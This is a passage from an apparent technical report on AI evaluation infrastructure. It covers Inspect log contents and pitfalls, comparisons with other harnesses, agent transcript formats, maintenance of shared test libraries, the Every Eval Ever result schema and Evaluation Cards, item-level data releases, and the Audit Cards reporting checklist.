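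This covers most of what a reader needs to explain a difference between two scores. Each sample also records which limit stopped it, so a reader can tell a timeout from a wrong answer. The log has no dedicated field for a hash of the dataset, a hash of the model's weights or the hardware. A reader can calculate dataset hashes from the inputs and targets in the full log, and these would have exposed HELM's mismatched product listings. The tester has to add the weights hash and the hardware as notes, because neither can be worked out from the log.

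Inspect saves logs either as compressed binary `.eval` files, the default, or as plain-text `.json` files, which are typically eight times as large. Agent logs can grow large because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds one message and the log stores every request in full, a run of N steps takes up 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 messages. For 200 steps, that is 20,100 stored messages, of which only 200 are different. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has been able to store repeated messages once, and the UK AI Security Institute has seen logs of typical agent benchmarks shrink about tenfold.

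Some logs still reach several gigabytes. A reader can open the header alone, which contains everything except the samples, or a set of summaries with each sample's input, target, score and any error. The summaries leave out images and shorten long text in the notes. The reader can use them to find unusual samples quickly, then open those in full.

### What an auditor should look for

The status "success" means the run finished, but some samples may have crashed if the tester's settings allowed crashes. If 10 of 100 samples crashed and the model passed 63, its accuracy is 63% if the crashed samples count as failures and 70% if they are excluded. The log lists how many samples there were in total and how many were completed, scored and unscored, so an auditor can check which calculation the tester used.

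The log records the code revision with a flag called `dirty`, which is set when the tester's copy of the code contained changes missing from the saved revision. Researchers often work this way, and properly so, but an auditor can't recover the exact code from a log with this flag set.

By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed. For all other calls, the log contains Inspect's own representation of the messages. The UK AI Security Institute considers this enough to verify that the expected data was sent and received. That is probably enough for a programmer, but it gives an auditor little evidence, because some faults appear only late in a long conversation. One bug, which developers fixed in October 2026, changed inputs and outputs already in the log if an agent later edited a message. The option `--log-model-api`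 keeps every raw call, and an audit format could require it. For several providers, Inspect also records an ID for each request, except in batch mode, so a cooperative provider could look up the original.

The institute tells users to read logs through Inspect's Python library rather than directly, because the file type varies. Programs in other languages can use a command that prints any log as plain JSON, and a second command prints the schema. These are good tools, but reading the evidence depends on software that changes every few days. Until late October 2026, some truncated logs opened as if empty, without an error. An auditor who must keep evidence for years should store the plain JSON and its schema next to the compressed file.

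If a run breaks off, Inspect can retry it, reusing the completed samples and writing a new log with the same task ID. A log that looks complete may therefore combine answers from different days, and a hosted model may have changed in between. Inspect matches old samples to new ones by ID. It won't reuse automatically numbered samples after its own shuffle function has run, but it can't detect shuffling by other means. An auditor should ask for every log with the same task ID.

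Testers can also correct scores afterwards. Inspect's editing function keeps the old score, records the author, time and reason for the change, and recalculates the average. If the CORE-Bench team had regraded its eight tasks this way, readers would have the list of old and new grades that is now missing. But the edit history can't rule out dishonest changes, because Inspect's guide also shows how to change a log in any other way and save it, and the author's name is just text that the editor types in.

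Logs from untrusted sources can also be dangerous, because whoever writes a log controls every field, including the names of code files. Opening a log doesn't run those files, but retrying or rescoring it can. Auditors who rescore a company's outputs should therefore work on an isolated machine.

### How other harnesses differ

*EvalSense* (2026), which presents an extension of Inspect, groups EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness with tools that mainly run models on standard tasks and datasets. A task is usually a short configuration file that sets the dataset, the prompt template, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. The harness is particularly useful for open models, because it can read their token probabilities directly. Many companies that sell access to a model don't provide those probabilities, so for a multiple-choice question the tester has to let the model write an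 answer and extract the chosen letter from it. This is a different test, even if the benchmark's name stays the same.

HELM fixes more in advance. Its recipes specify the choice of items, the prompt, the temperature, the text that ends an answer and the metrics, but they don't cover the hosting service or the versions of the underlying libraries.

Harbor takes a different approach, suited to agents. The team behind Terminal-Bench built it after finding that other people were using the benchmark's software to run their own tests. A Harbor task consists of an instruction, a container and a test script. The script checks what the agent left in the container, so very different agents, including commercial ones such as Claude Code, can take the same test. *harbor 0.27.0* (Shaw, 2026), the package page for the release of 21 November 2026, calls Harbor the official harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0.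 Terminal-Bench (2025) reported that "virtually every frontier lab" had used the benchmark's first version.

Harbor does less to hold the agent constant than any other part of an evaluation. If the tester doesn't choose a reasoning setting, the agent uses its default, which its maker can change. Testers can also pick an agent by name from a public registry. If they leave out the version, Harbor installs the latest one, but the saved settings keep only the name the tester typed, so the same settings file can install a different version later.

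| Harness | What it standardizes | What it leaves open | What its records omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | the building blocks of a test, and a detailed log | the quality of the test, and settings that nobody chose | hashes of data and weights, hardware, most raw calls |
| lm-evaluation-harness | prompts and scoring for a large set of benchmarks | the serving software and hardware | item-level outputs, unless the tester asks for them |
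| HELM | complete recipes for a fixed set of tests | the hosting service and library versions | some of the software behind a run |
| Harbor | the task's container and its final check | the agent's version and default settings | details that the agent itself doesn't report |

Inspect's catalogue, the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, includes tests in Harbor's format, which run in Inspect through a connecting package. A tester can therefore use the two harnesses together, running Harbor tasks and getting an Inspect log.

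### Moving agent transcripts between tools

Investigators need an agent's transcript to see how it reached its answer and to spot cheating or a broken tool. The Harbor team designed a common format for these transcripts, the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF). According to Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, each file records the agent's name, version and model, followed by a list of numbered steps. Each step includes its source (the user, the agent or the system) and the message. The agent's own steps can also include reasoning, tool calls, results, token counts and cost. A validator checks, for example, that the numbering has no gaps and that every tool result belongs to a real call.

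Harbor produces these files for at least six agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Other organisations have taken up the format within about a year:

- Transluce, a research lab, can import the files into Docent, its tool for analysing transcripts.
- NVIDIA's agent software can write them, although NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* shows that the feature is off by default.
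- The project behind the programming language Go has an experimental package for the format.
- An independent Python package, *atif*, implements version 1.8.

This is progress, but different versions of the format are already appearing. NVIDIA's *nat.atif* describes data models that follow Harbor's but with the company's own "relaxations", so a file that passes NVIDIA's checks might fail Harbor's.

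The format also leaves out the test score, which Harbor keeps in separate files. Its closing totals cover tokens, cost and the number of steps. Harbor lets one agent continue from another's transcript, with a warning that the conversion may drop system messages, images and details specific to the first agent. Harbor also doesn't restore the files in the container, so an auditor can read such a transcript but can't use it to restart the test from the middle.

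Many researchers still write their own formats. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reduces every step to two fields, a role and a text. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) uses five, including a status that software infers by applying rules to the step's output. If no rule matches, the status becomes "ok", and a later reader could easily mistake this guess for something the agent's software had recorded. Companies that monitor agents in daily use can also choose OpenTelemetry, whose conventions for recording agent activity are gaining adopters, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

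### What open code gives a tester

Anyone can read the code of an open harness and find out, for instance, that `includes()` would accept "117". With a closed tool, a customer would have to guess this from strange results. Anyone can also rerun the test, and Inspect makes this easier with a command that turns a log into a settings file for a new run. When one user reports a fault, everyone who updates gets the fix.

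Smaller organisations gain most from an open harness because they don't have to build everything themselves. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and other risks, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo cited Inspect features that would have taken it months to build. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, however, the company said it expected a general tool to be less efficient for its needs and to get new features more slowly.

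Two people who install the same version of an open test package may use different models or hardware, and even the code they run may differ. The November 2026 release of Inspect Evals, the shared library of tests for Inspect, accepts any version of Inspect from 0.3.285 upwards and any recent version of several data libraries. This is normal practice in software and makes installation easier, but a library update can change a test without anyone noticing. Testers who want an exact repeat have to save a complete list of installed versions or the whole container.

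Nor does openness make a test valid: Terminal-Bench's faulty tasks were public too.

### Keeping a shared library correct

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals, which had more than 70 tests at the time and now has over 200. Volunteers did much of the early work in groups of five to ten engineers, each of which had a project manager and ran for five weeks. They wrote a plan, rebuilt a published benchmark in Inspect and checked one another's code in pairs. Someone also read the logs to see whether broken tools were making the models fail.

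The main check was to run leading models and compare the scores with the published ones. A difference of more than 5% required an investigation. Such differences were fairly common because the benchmark's creators hadn't published settings such as the temperature. Running a whole benchmark was often too expensive, so volunteers used a random subset, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the items.

A check of this size can catch only large faults. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, the published score is 70%, and the 5% means percentage points. A 20% subset has 100 items, so the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 4.6 points. A faultless copy would fall outside the 5-point band by chance about a quarter of the time, and a copy with a bug that lowers the score by 3 points would pass more often than not. Comparing answers item by item would be a much stronger check, but it requires the creators'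 item-level data.

The maintainers also need to decide how many times to run each test item. They run 100 random items ten times each and calculate v, the average variance between repeats of the same item, and b, the variance between the items' average scores. They then choose a number of repeats, K, that makes v/K much smaller than b. With v = 0.10 and b = 0.15, for example, five repeats reduce v/K to 0.02, and further repeats add little precision.

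Much of the work is ongoing. Whenever someone updated a test, the maintainers had to repeat the manual checks, which Abbas and colleagues call a substantial overhead. In 2025 Arcadia Impact, the organisation then running the library, asked donors for $50,000 to keep it going, and argued that users would otherwise depend on abandoned research code. The Inspect Evals project has since written instructions for AI coding agents to do some of this work, such as checking transcripts, repairing failed software tests and reviewing the whole collection for a particular fault.

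The library has also become less open to new code. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) names Generality Labs, a London non-profit, as the maintainer, and accepts code only from pre-approved contributors. Everyone else can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it, or list their own test in a public register. Asking for logs is a good rule because they provide evidence of the problem. The register lets the collection grow without adding to the maintainers' work, but a listing is only a link to someone else's code, so users shouldn't assume that the code has had the same checks as the library's own tests.

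### One harness, one bug

Abbas and colleagues warn that a central library could spread its errors through the whole field, and that if everyone used the same tests, they might all overlook the same abilities. The concern applies even more to the harness that the library runs on. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has built its testing platform on Inspect, which Apollo Research and several government institutions also use. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the users of Inspect. If three of these organisations get the same score, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one fault in Inspect could have affected all three.

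Such faults do occur. UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026, with repairs that include these:

- Two standard scorers, `exact()` and `f1()`, gave a perfect score if the correct answer became empty after clean-up, which might happen if it consisted only of punctuation.
- Blank options in multiple-choice questions shifted the letters of the answers.
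- When a tester ran several local models at once through Hugging Face's library, Inspect could use the first request's model and settings for the others.
- Long answers from Google's Gemini models stopped at a limit on output per request.

The changelog doesn't name any published scores that these bugs changed, and some of the bugs occur only under unusual conditions. The Gemini bug is particularly awkward because a fault in the connection to one company's models can put that company at a disadvantage in every comparison. A fault in a shared scorer tends to affect all models, so their ranking may not change.

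Many separate harnesses would have more bugs in total, and fewer people would look for each one. The public changelog also supports the case for a shared tool, since a private harness could have had the same scoring bug for years without any outsider knowing. Once a scoring bug is fixed, testers who kept their logs can grade the old outputs again without paying for new ones, but a bug in the prompt or the connection means repeating the run.

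It is probably better to have one widely used harness and at least one independent alternative for checking important results. Hugging Face found the cause of LLaMA 65B's low MMLU score by comparing harnesses. The alternative must not share the part suspected of causing the error. Running a Harbor task through Inspect retests the connection to the model, but it uses the same test script. A tool that extends Inspect shares most of Inspect's faults.

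Maintainers could also issue recall notices, as manufacturers do for defective products. Inspect's logs record package versions, so if a notice named the affected versions and functions, anyone with a collection of logs could search it for scores that need rechecking.

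## What a shared record of a test result contains

Real collections contain logs from different harnesses, which makes them harder to search for scores that need rechecking. Many published scores have no log and appear only in a leaderboard or a research paper. Every Eval Ever converts logs, leaderboard rows and scores from papers into one format and stores them in a public database. The group behind it has more than 500 members, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*.

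The fields are a compromise between what readers need and what testers write down. Batzner and colleagues included a field if an existing tool or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected other testers to be able to supply it. Testers can put other information in free-form `additional_details` sections.

### One record, field by field

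The record below is invented and slightly simplified, but it follows version 0.2.2 of the schema. In it, a company called Example Lab has tested its own model, Tern 2, for toxic replies.

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "safe-replies/example-lab_tern-2/1790812800",
  "evaluation_timestamp": "2026-03-02",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1790812800",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
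    "source_organization_name": "Example Lab",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "example-harness", "version": "2.1"},
  "model_info": {
    "id": "example-lab/tern-2",
    "inference_platform": "example-cloud"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "Safe Replies",
    "source_data": {
      "source_type": "hf_dataset",
      "hf_repo": "example-lab/safe-replies"
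    },
    "metric_config": {
      "metric_id": "toxic_share",
      "lower_is_better": true,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1,
      "llm_scoring": {"judge": "example-judge-1"}
    },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.31,
      "uncertainty": {"standard_error": 0.015, "n_samples": 1000}
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 1.0, "max_tokens": 20}
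    }
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
    "format": "jsonl",
    "path": "tern-2_samples.jsonl",
    "checksum": "5be1...",
    "rows": 1000
  }
}
```

Someone who saw only "Tern 2, Safe Replies, 0.31" could misread the score in many ways.

| Field | What it shows here | Likely misreading without it |
|---|---|---|
| `evaluator_relationship` | Example Lab tested its own model | an independent tester got this score |
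| `evaluation_timestamp` | the test ran in March 2026 | the test ran in October, when someone created the record |
| `eval_library` | which harness ran the test, and its version | scores from any other harness are comparable |
| `inference_platform` | a hosting company ran the model | every other host would get the same score |
| `lower_is_better` | 0.31 is better than 0.40 | a model with 0.40 is safer |
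| `min_score`, `max_score` | 31% of the replies were toxic | 0.31% were toxic |
| `llm_scoring` | another AI model judged the replies | people judged them |
| `uncertainty` | the standard error is 1.5 points | a rival with 0.33 is clearly worse |
| `temperature` | the model chose its words partly at random | a second run would produce the same replies |
| `max_tokens` | every reply stopped after 20 tokens | 31% of full-length replies are toxic |
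| `detailed_evaluation_results` | a file with all 1,000 replies exists | nobody can check the grading |

Batzner and colleagues sort the fields into five blocks. The source block separates scores that someone copied from a paper or leaderboard (`documentation`) from those that came directly from a run (`evaluation_run`). Its `evaluator_relationship` field covers only the tester's relationship to the model, so a reader has to work out from the dataset's address that Example Lab also published the Safe Replies dataset.

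The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* from July 2026 lists 79 open comments on the schema, several of them about the same field. One unsettled case was LLM Stats, a website that collects scores from other sources. A proposed change would classify its records by who produced the original score. Until contributors agree on a rule, some scores labelled "third-party" may be a developer's own figures that someone else copied.

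The model block identifies the model and how the tester accessed it. It lists an `inference_platform` for a hosted model, or an `inference_engine` and its version number for a model run on the tester's own computer. The third block contains the generation settings. The results block can hold several scores from one run, each with its own metric and date. The record stores grades such as low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, with a list of what each number means.

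The fifth block is optional. It is a separate file with one entry per test item, such as this one:

```json
{
  "evaluation_id": "safe-replies/example-lab_tern-2/1790812800",
  "sample_id": "17",
  "sample_hash": "9c1f...",
  "interaction_type": "single_turn",
  "input": {"raw": "Write a note to my neighbour about his dog."},
  "output": {"raw": "Dear neighbour, your dog barked all night again. If you do not shut it up, I"},
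  "evaluation": {"score": 0}
}
```

The reply breaks off just as it may be turning into a threat, and the judge gave it a toxicity score of 0. The main record shows the 20-token limit, but only the item-level file shows how the limit affected the score. The content hash lets readers match items even if their ID numbers change. For conversations and agents, a list of messages and tool calls replaces the single output.

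### The price of accepting almost anything

A strict schema would have excluded most existing results, so few fields are mandatory and the records are sparse. On average across the 31 formats, weighted equally, 77% of entries identify the metric, 30% give the number of test items and 3% give the model's size. If every entry counts equally instead, the share that names the hosting platform falls from 27% to under 2%, probably because alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, supplied 71% of the entries.

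Batzner and colleagues leave unknown settings blank instead of assuming a default. This is the right choice, because a missing temperature recorded as 0 would look like the tester's decision. But contributors mark gaps in two ways. The platform field is absent in 80.6% of runs and contains "unknown" in another 18.4%. A program that looks only for absent fields would treat that 18.4% as complete. In July, the project had not yet decided whether "unknown" was suitable for every type of field.

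Each run gets its own random identifier. A fingerprint calculated from the model, benchmark and settings would detect duplicates automatically, but so many settings are left blank that quite different runs would get the same fingerprint, and a database that merged them would lose evidence. With random identifiers, LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores remain separate records, each with its harness listed.

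Anyone who counts or averages the records has to deal with the duplicates. If a paper, a leaderboard and a score-collecting website all report the same run, it may count three times. Inconsistent names can also distort the counts. In the project's list of the most-tested models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" is seventh with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is eighth with 604, but combined they would be second.

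Storing average scores and the results for individual items in separate files lets readers search many results without downloading every answer, and lets testers publish a score while keeping the questions private. But the link between the files can break, or someone can replace one of them. The main record therefore gives the item file's location, number of rows and checksum (a short code that changes if the file's contents change).

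### Converters and checks

Few testers would retype their logs into a new format, so Batzner and colleagues provide converters that do it automatically for HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness. Contributors have added fifteen more for leaderboards and other public sources. The converters have to restructure data as well as rename fields. HELM spreads a run over at least four files, which its converter combines. EleutherAI's harness puts the metric and an answer filter in a single label, such as `exact_match,none`, which its converter splits.

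Conversion can also introduce errors. If a log from EleutherAI's harness has no numeric score for an item, the converter gives the item a score of 0 and marks the answer as wrong, contrary to the project's own rule about unknown values. If an Inspect log has no score for an item, the converter scores the answer by comparing it with the reference, so the harness named in the record did not produce that score. A field for the origin of each item's score would solve both problems.

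Before a record enters the database, a validator checks that the required fields are present and that each value has the right type. It also warns about likely duplicates. Testers can run these checks on their own computers first. The validator can't check whether a value is true. For instance, HELM's official settings for the WikiFact test specify five outputs per question, but the saved file contains only one for each. A record with this mismatch would still pass the field and type checks.

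On 4 May 2026, the database covered 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the number of results at about 230,000. The true number of models is lower because some are listed under more than one name. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most-tested systems. Estimates of the cost of repeating the runs range from about $4,100, assuming a very cheap model and no AI judge, to $368,000, assuming an expensive model and a judge. Records can also appear on Hugging Face's Community Evals pages, according to the EvalEval Coalition.

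### Evaluation Cards

Raw records are hard to read, and some are easy to misinterpret. According to the July review, the schema has no flag for an average over several benchmarks, so HELM's "Mean win rate" looks like another benchmark. Evaluation Cards, a website from the same coalition, combines the records with descriptions of benchmarks and models and sorts them into a hierarchy.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) bases its design on 52 papers and a series of interviews. The abstract reports 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while the main text reports 12 and 101,955. The main text is probably right about the number of results, since the EvalEval Coalition's June 2026 snapshot also has 101,955.

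Each score gets a path with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite (a named collection of benchmarks), the benchmark, a split (a part of the benchmark) and the metric. The claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", for example, becomes:

MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced-math → accuracy

The path shows that the score is for one part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis, not for every benchmark called MATH.

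The website then calculates four signals:

- **Reproducibility** shows whether the record has the settings needed to rerun the test. In the paper, these are the temperature and the output limit, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents.
- **Completeness** is the average share of 28 documentation fields that contain information about a benchmark.
- **Provenance** shows who reported the score and whether anyone else reported it too. It also lists risks associated with the benchmark.
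- **Comparability** warns about a large gap between scores for the same model, benchmark and metric.

The comparability warning appears if:

(highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible score − minimum possible score) > 0.05

LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores give (63.7 − 48.8)/100 = 0.149, well above the threshold. The formula doesn't work for perplexity, which has no maximum.

The default view gives the signals in plain language for policymakers, and a research view lists the missing fields, but neither gives a grade. The EvalEval Coalition tells policymakers that the cards do not replace an audit.

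### What the cards found

Ghosh and colleagues' main findings have very different denominators.

| What they counted | Finding |
|---|---|
| 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% (48,698) lack at least one basic setting |
| 180 model–benchmark pairs with reports from both the developer and a third party | developers filled in 0.0% of the basic fields, third parties 16.6% |
| 635 benchmarks | the median benchmark has 10.7% of its documentation |
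| 49,865 model–benchmark pairs | 98.2% have only one reporting party |
| 181 groups of scores from more than one organization | 51.9% (94) differ by more than the 5% threshold |

The 96.5% figure describes the database more reliably than the testers, because a developer may have published the temperature in an appendix while the converter read only a leaderboard's column of scores. The coalition treats an empty field as "a claim not made", which is too strong for copied records. The same problem could affect the comparison between developers and third parties if their scores tend to reach the database by different routes. Even so, the database contained none of the basic settings behind the developers' scores on those 180 pairs.

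The completeness figure partly measures the project's own coverage. Many of the 28 fields come from automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Those fields were therefore empty for the other 424, however well their creators had documented the benchmarks.

The 51.9% figure may overstate how often testers truly disagree, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling noise. Suppose two organizations run the same model on the same 45 items with identical settings, and the variance between repeats of an item averages 0.10. The standard deviation of the difference between their totals is √(2 × 45 × 0.10) = 3 items. A gap of at least three items, or 6.7 points, would trigger a warning and would occur by chance about 40% of the time. On 1,000 items, the standard deviation is about 14 items and a warning requires a gap of more than 50, so chance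 would almost never trigger one. A threshold based on the standard error would produce fewer false warnings on small tests and detect smaller real differences on large ones.

The corpus is also not a random sample. It overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. The groups with scores from several organizations are a particularly small and unusual part of it. Among all pairs with more than one reporting party, Ghosh and colleagues found gaps above the threshold in only 7.2%. The figures help show which information is missing from public records, but they can't give the error rate of AI testing in general.

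The database has since grown. The website's live front page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, lists 134,652 combinations. Of these, 78% lack at least one setup item, and the rate of large gaps between parties is 21%.

The measure changed, so the fall from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show that reporting improved. The EvalEval Coalition's *Signal definitions* now lists eight setup items, some of which apply only to certain kinds of run. A record can satisfy an item by filling in any one of several fields, so it can pass on "decoding" without giving the temperature. If a record has no sign that the test involved an agent, the website skips the items on context handling and the number of attempts. This means a tester who never mentions the scaffold has less to disclose. It would be better to mark the type of test as unknown and count that as a gap.

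### The case for releasing every answer

Even a complete record of a test's settings can't show whether a question was bad. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that testers should publish the items, answers and scores by default. It presents OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. The OpenEval website gives different totals, with 8 million responses to 225,000 items.

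Every Eval Ever organizes its records by run, while OpenEval organizes them by question and attaches each model's answers. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the text the model received, which may include extra instructions or worked examples. If a model graded the answer, the entry can name the grader and include its checklist.

These data can help find faulty questions. For each question, an analyst calculates the correlation between the models' scores on it and their total scores on all the others. A good question has a high correlation because stronger models tend to get it right. In results from 66 models on 567 MMLU questions, one question had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near zero or negative, so models that did well on the rest of the test tended to do no better on them, or did worse. This can happen when a question is ambiguous or its answer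 key is wrong, so a person can check the questions with low correlations.

Item-level data can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, contains puzzles such as this: wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, so what is Emily afraid of? When the analysts grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups closely followed the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models may have tended to name certain animals whatever the puzzle. A model that often answers "wolf", perhaps because people fear wolves, would get many questions right without deduction, and the average score would not reveal this.

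There are serious objections to releasing everything, most commonly that AI companies may train on published test items, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores meaningless. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* answers that developers can filter out items they know about, and that outsiders can use published answers to investigate suspected cheating. But filtering depends on developers wanting to do it, and investigations help only after the damage is done, since nobody can make a published question secret again. The paper's practical suggestions are stronger: keeping some items private, delaying the release, or giving access only to verified researchers.

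Privacy is another obstacle. A test built from real conversations may contain names, health problems or business secrets, and removing the names may not be enough to hide who wrote the messages. Tests of dangerous abilities are even harder to share. If a model complies with a tester's request for help with a biological weapon, the item-level file contains that help. Publishing the file would be irresponsible, even though it might help others check the grading.

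A partial release would often be enough. A paired comparison of two models, or a search for items that strong models fail, needs only a code for each item and whether each model passed. Testers could publish the codes and results for almost every benchmark and restrict the text to approved readers. The fault in bAbI would have been harder to explain from codes and results alone, because the analysts had to see the answers. For ordinary benchmarks that are already public, there is little reason to withhold the text.

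Cost is a weaker objection. Testers have already generated the answers, so they only need to convert, check and upload them. Long-term storage and maintenance cost more, but a shared archive can spread that expense.

### Croissant Tasks and Eval Factsheets

*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) presents a format for describing a test so that software can build and run it, whereas a record of a result describes a test that has already been run. The format separates the problem from the solution. In the paper's simplified MMLU example, the problem file specifies the dataset, the answer format (a letter from A to D) and the metric (accuracy). A solution file refers to the problem and adds the model, its outputs and its score.

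One proposal is for AI agents to write a new program from a benchmark's description in a Croissant file, because old code often stops working. A test of this approach covered five benchmark papers, with one model from each paper and up to three prompts from a human helper. On average, the agents correctly implemented 97.1% of the metrics when working from the Croissant file and 90% when working from the paper's PDF. The whole difference came from a brain-scan benchmark called NOVA, where the figures were 85.7% and 50%; both methods reached 100% on the other four. The test shows that the approach can work, but it is only weak evidence that agents do better with the Croissant file than with the paper.

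A new program also tests a claim in a different way. If it reproduces the result, the result doesn't depend on an accident in the original code, but if the score changes, the reader still has to find out why. The simplified MMLU file would not have prevented LLaMA 65B from getting two different scores, because it doesn't specify how the program turns the model's probabilities into an answer letter. The full format can include such details, but someone has to supply them.

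*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) covers the reasoning behind a test. Its form has 27 questions about who made the test and why, what it measures, where the data came from, how the scoring works and what could make the result unreliable. A factsheet for Safe Replies would explain what counts as toxic and whether anyone had compared the AI judge with human judges. The example record contains none of this. The answers are mostly for human readers, though, and a factsheet describes the method once without recording the settings of each run.

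| Format | What it describes | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | a run, its settings and its scores | an explanation of what the test measures |
| Evaluation Cards | gaps and conflicts across many records | the missing information |
| OpenEval | a question and each model's answers to it | a search tool for results that exist only as averages |
| Croissant Tasks | the instructions for a test, and solutions to it | a check that the instructions are complete |
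| Eval Factsheets | the purpose, method and weaknesses of a test | the settings and outputs of a run |

The formats overlap enough that testers could enter the same information several times. Evaluation Cards already avoids some of this by importing existing records instead of asking for new ones. A useful next step would be to link each result to a fixed version of the test's Croissant file and factsheet.

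### Tests that don't fit

Every Eval Ever works best for one model that reads and writes text. It only partly supports images and sound, and systems with several models are even harder to record. If a router sends easy questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model, the record has room for only one `model_info` entry, although the two models may have different settings and hosts. A tester can invent a name for the whole system and put the rest in `additional_details`, but a search for either model may then miss the result. The schema's maintainers plan to support such systems in a more modular version. OpenEval has the same limitation because it links each response to a single model.

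Human preference votes cause a different problem. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, people see two models' answers and choose the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, the probability that model A beats model B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Some tests ask people to vote between two models' answers and turn the votes into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead gives a model a 64% chance of winning a vote, whether the ratings are 1,100 and 1,000 or 1,500 and 1,400. A rating therefore means nothing without the other models in the pool, and it can change when new models or voters arrive, even if the model stays the same. A record with one model and one score leaves out the other models and the votes. To recalculate the rating, a reader would need every vote, with both models, both answers, the question, the date and some information about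 the voter. Some of that information is private, and a single vote has no correct answer to check it against.

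## From a test result to an audit report

A complete test record can still mislead. Suppose Example Lab, the invented company behind Tern 2, claims that "fewer than one in three replies is toxic" and cites its Safe Replies score of 0.31. Every field in the record is correct, including the 20-token limit on replies. An outside auditor repeats the test with a limit of 500 tokens and gets 0.38, so the claim is false for replies of ordinary length.

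To rely on that conclusion, a reader needs facts that neither test record contains. The reader needs to know the exact claim, because 0.31 might support a claim about very short replies, and which system was tested, because customers may get Tern 2 with a safety filter that the auditor never saw. The reader also needs to know the auditor's access, the criterion for passing, the methods, the evidence and the finding. If Example Lab paid the auditor, or read a draft and asked for changes, the report should disclose that. It should also specify when the conclusion expires, since Example Lab could replace the model a week later.

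### Audit Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for most of these facts. For each of its six features, the auditor should also justify their choices and state the assumptions and limitations. The paper scores how much of this information testers disclosed in 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced AI systems. A score of 0 means no information, 1 means minimal and 2 means comprehensive.

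| Feature | What the auditor should report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | expertise, training and background | 0.75 |
| What | system version, parts left out, risks examined, and changes that would make the result obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | test design, its link to the risk, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | access to the system and documents, time, staff and computing power | 0.35 |
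| Integrity | selection of the auditor, payment, conflicts of interest and confidentiality terms | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | outside review, a route for corrections, a summary and definitions | 1.10 |

The features come from 25 earlier papers. A first search produced only eight relevant ones, so Staufer and colleagues added work from neighbouring fields. They drew up 24 items that a report might include, scored how strongly each paper recommended each item, and grouped the items over four rounds. They also interviewed ten experts but left out two, whose off-the-record comments they couldn't clear in time. This method shows what researchers consider important, but it would take an experiment to show whether readers judge an audit better when they have a card.

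None of the 20 reports stated what would make its results obsolete. Only seven gave any information about access or resources, and only three about integrity. Those three mostly described the people hired for human comparisons, not the testers. Only six reports mentioned any form of review, but the average for review is inflated because the same feature also covers summaries and definitions.

Thirteen of the reports came from developers, so they aren't audits. The other seven came from Apollo Research, METR and government institutes. All seven scored zero for integrity, and only three scored above zero for access. That is a poor result for the testers whose independence matters most, but the sample is small and now rather old, so it can't show current practice.

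The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the audit was. A report that discloses that nobody reviewed the work, and explains why, gets full marks for that item. This sensibly rewards honesty about a weak audit. But the answers on an audit card are free text, so software can't easily compare a hundred cards. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that filling one in could burden small testers.

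### STREAM

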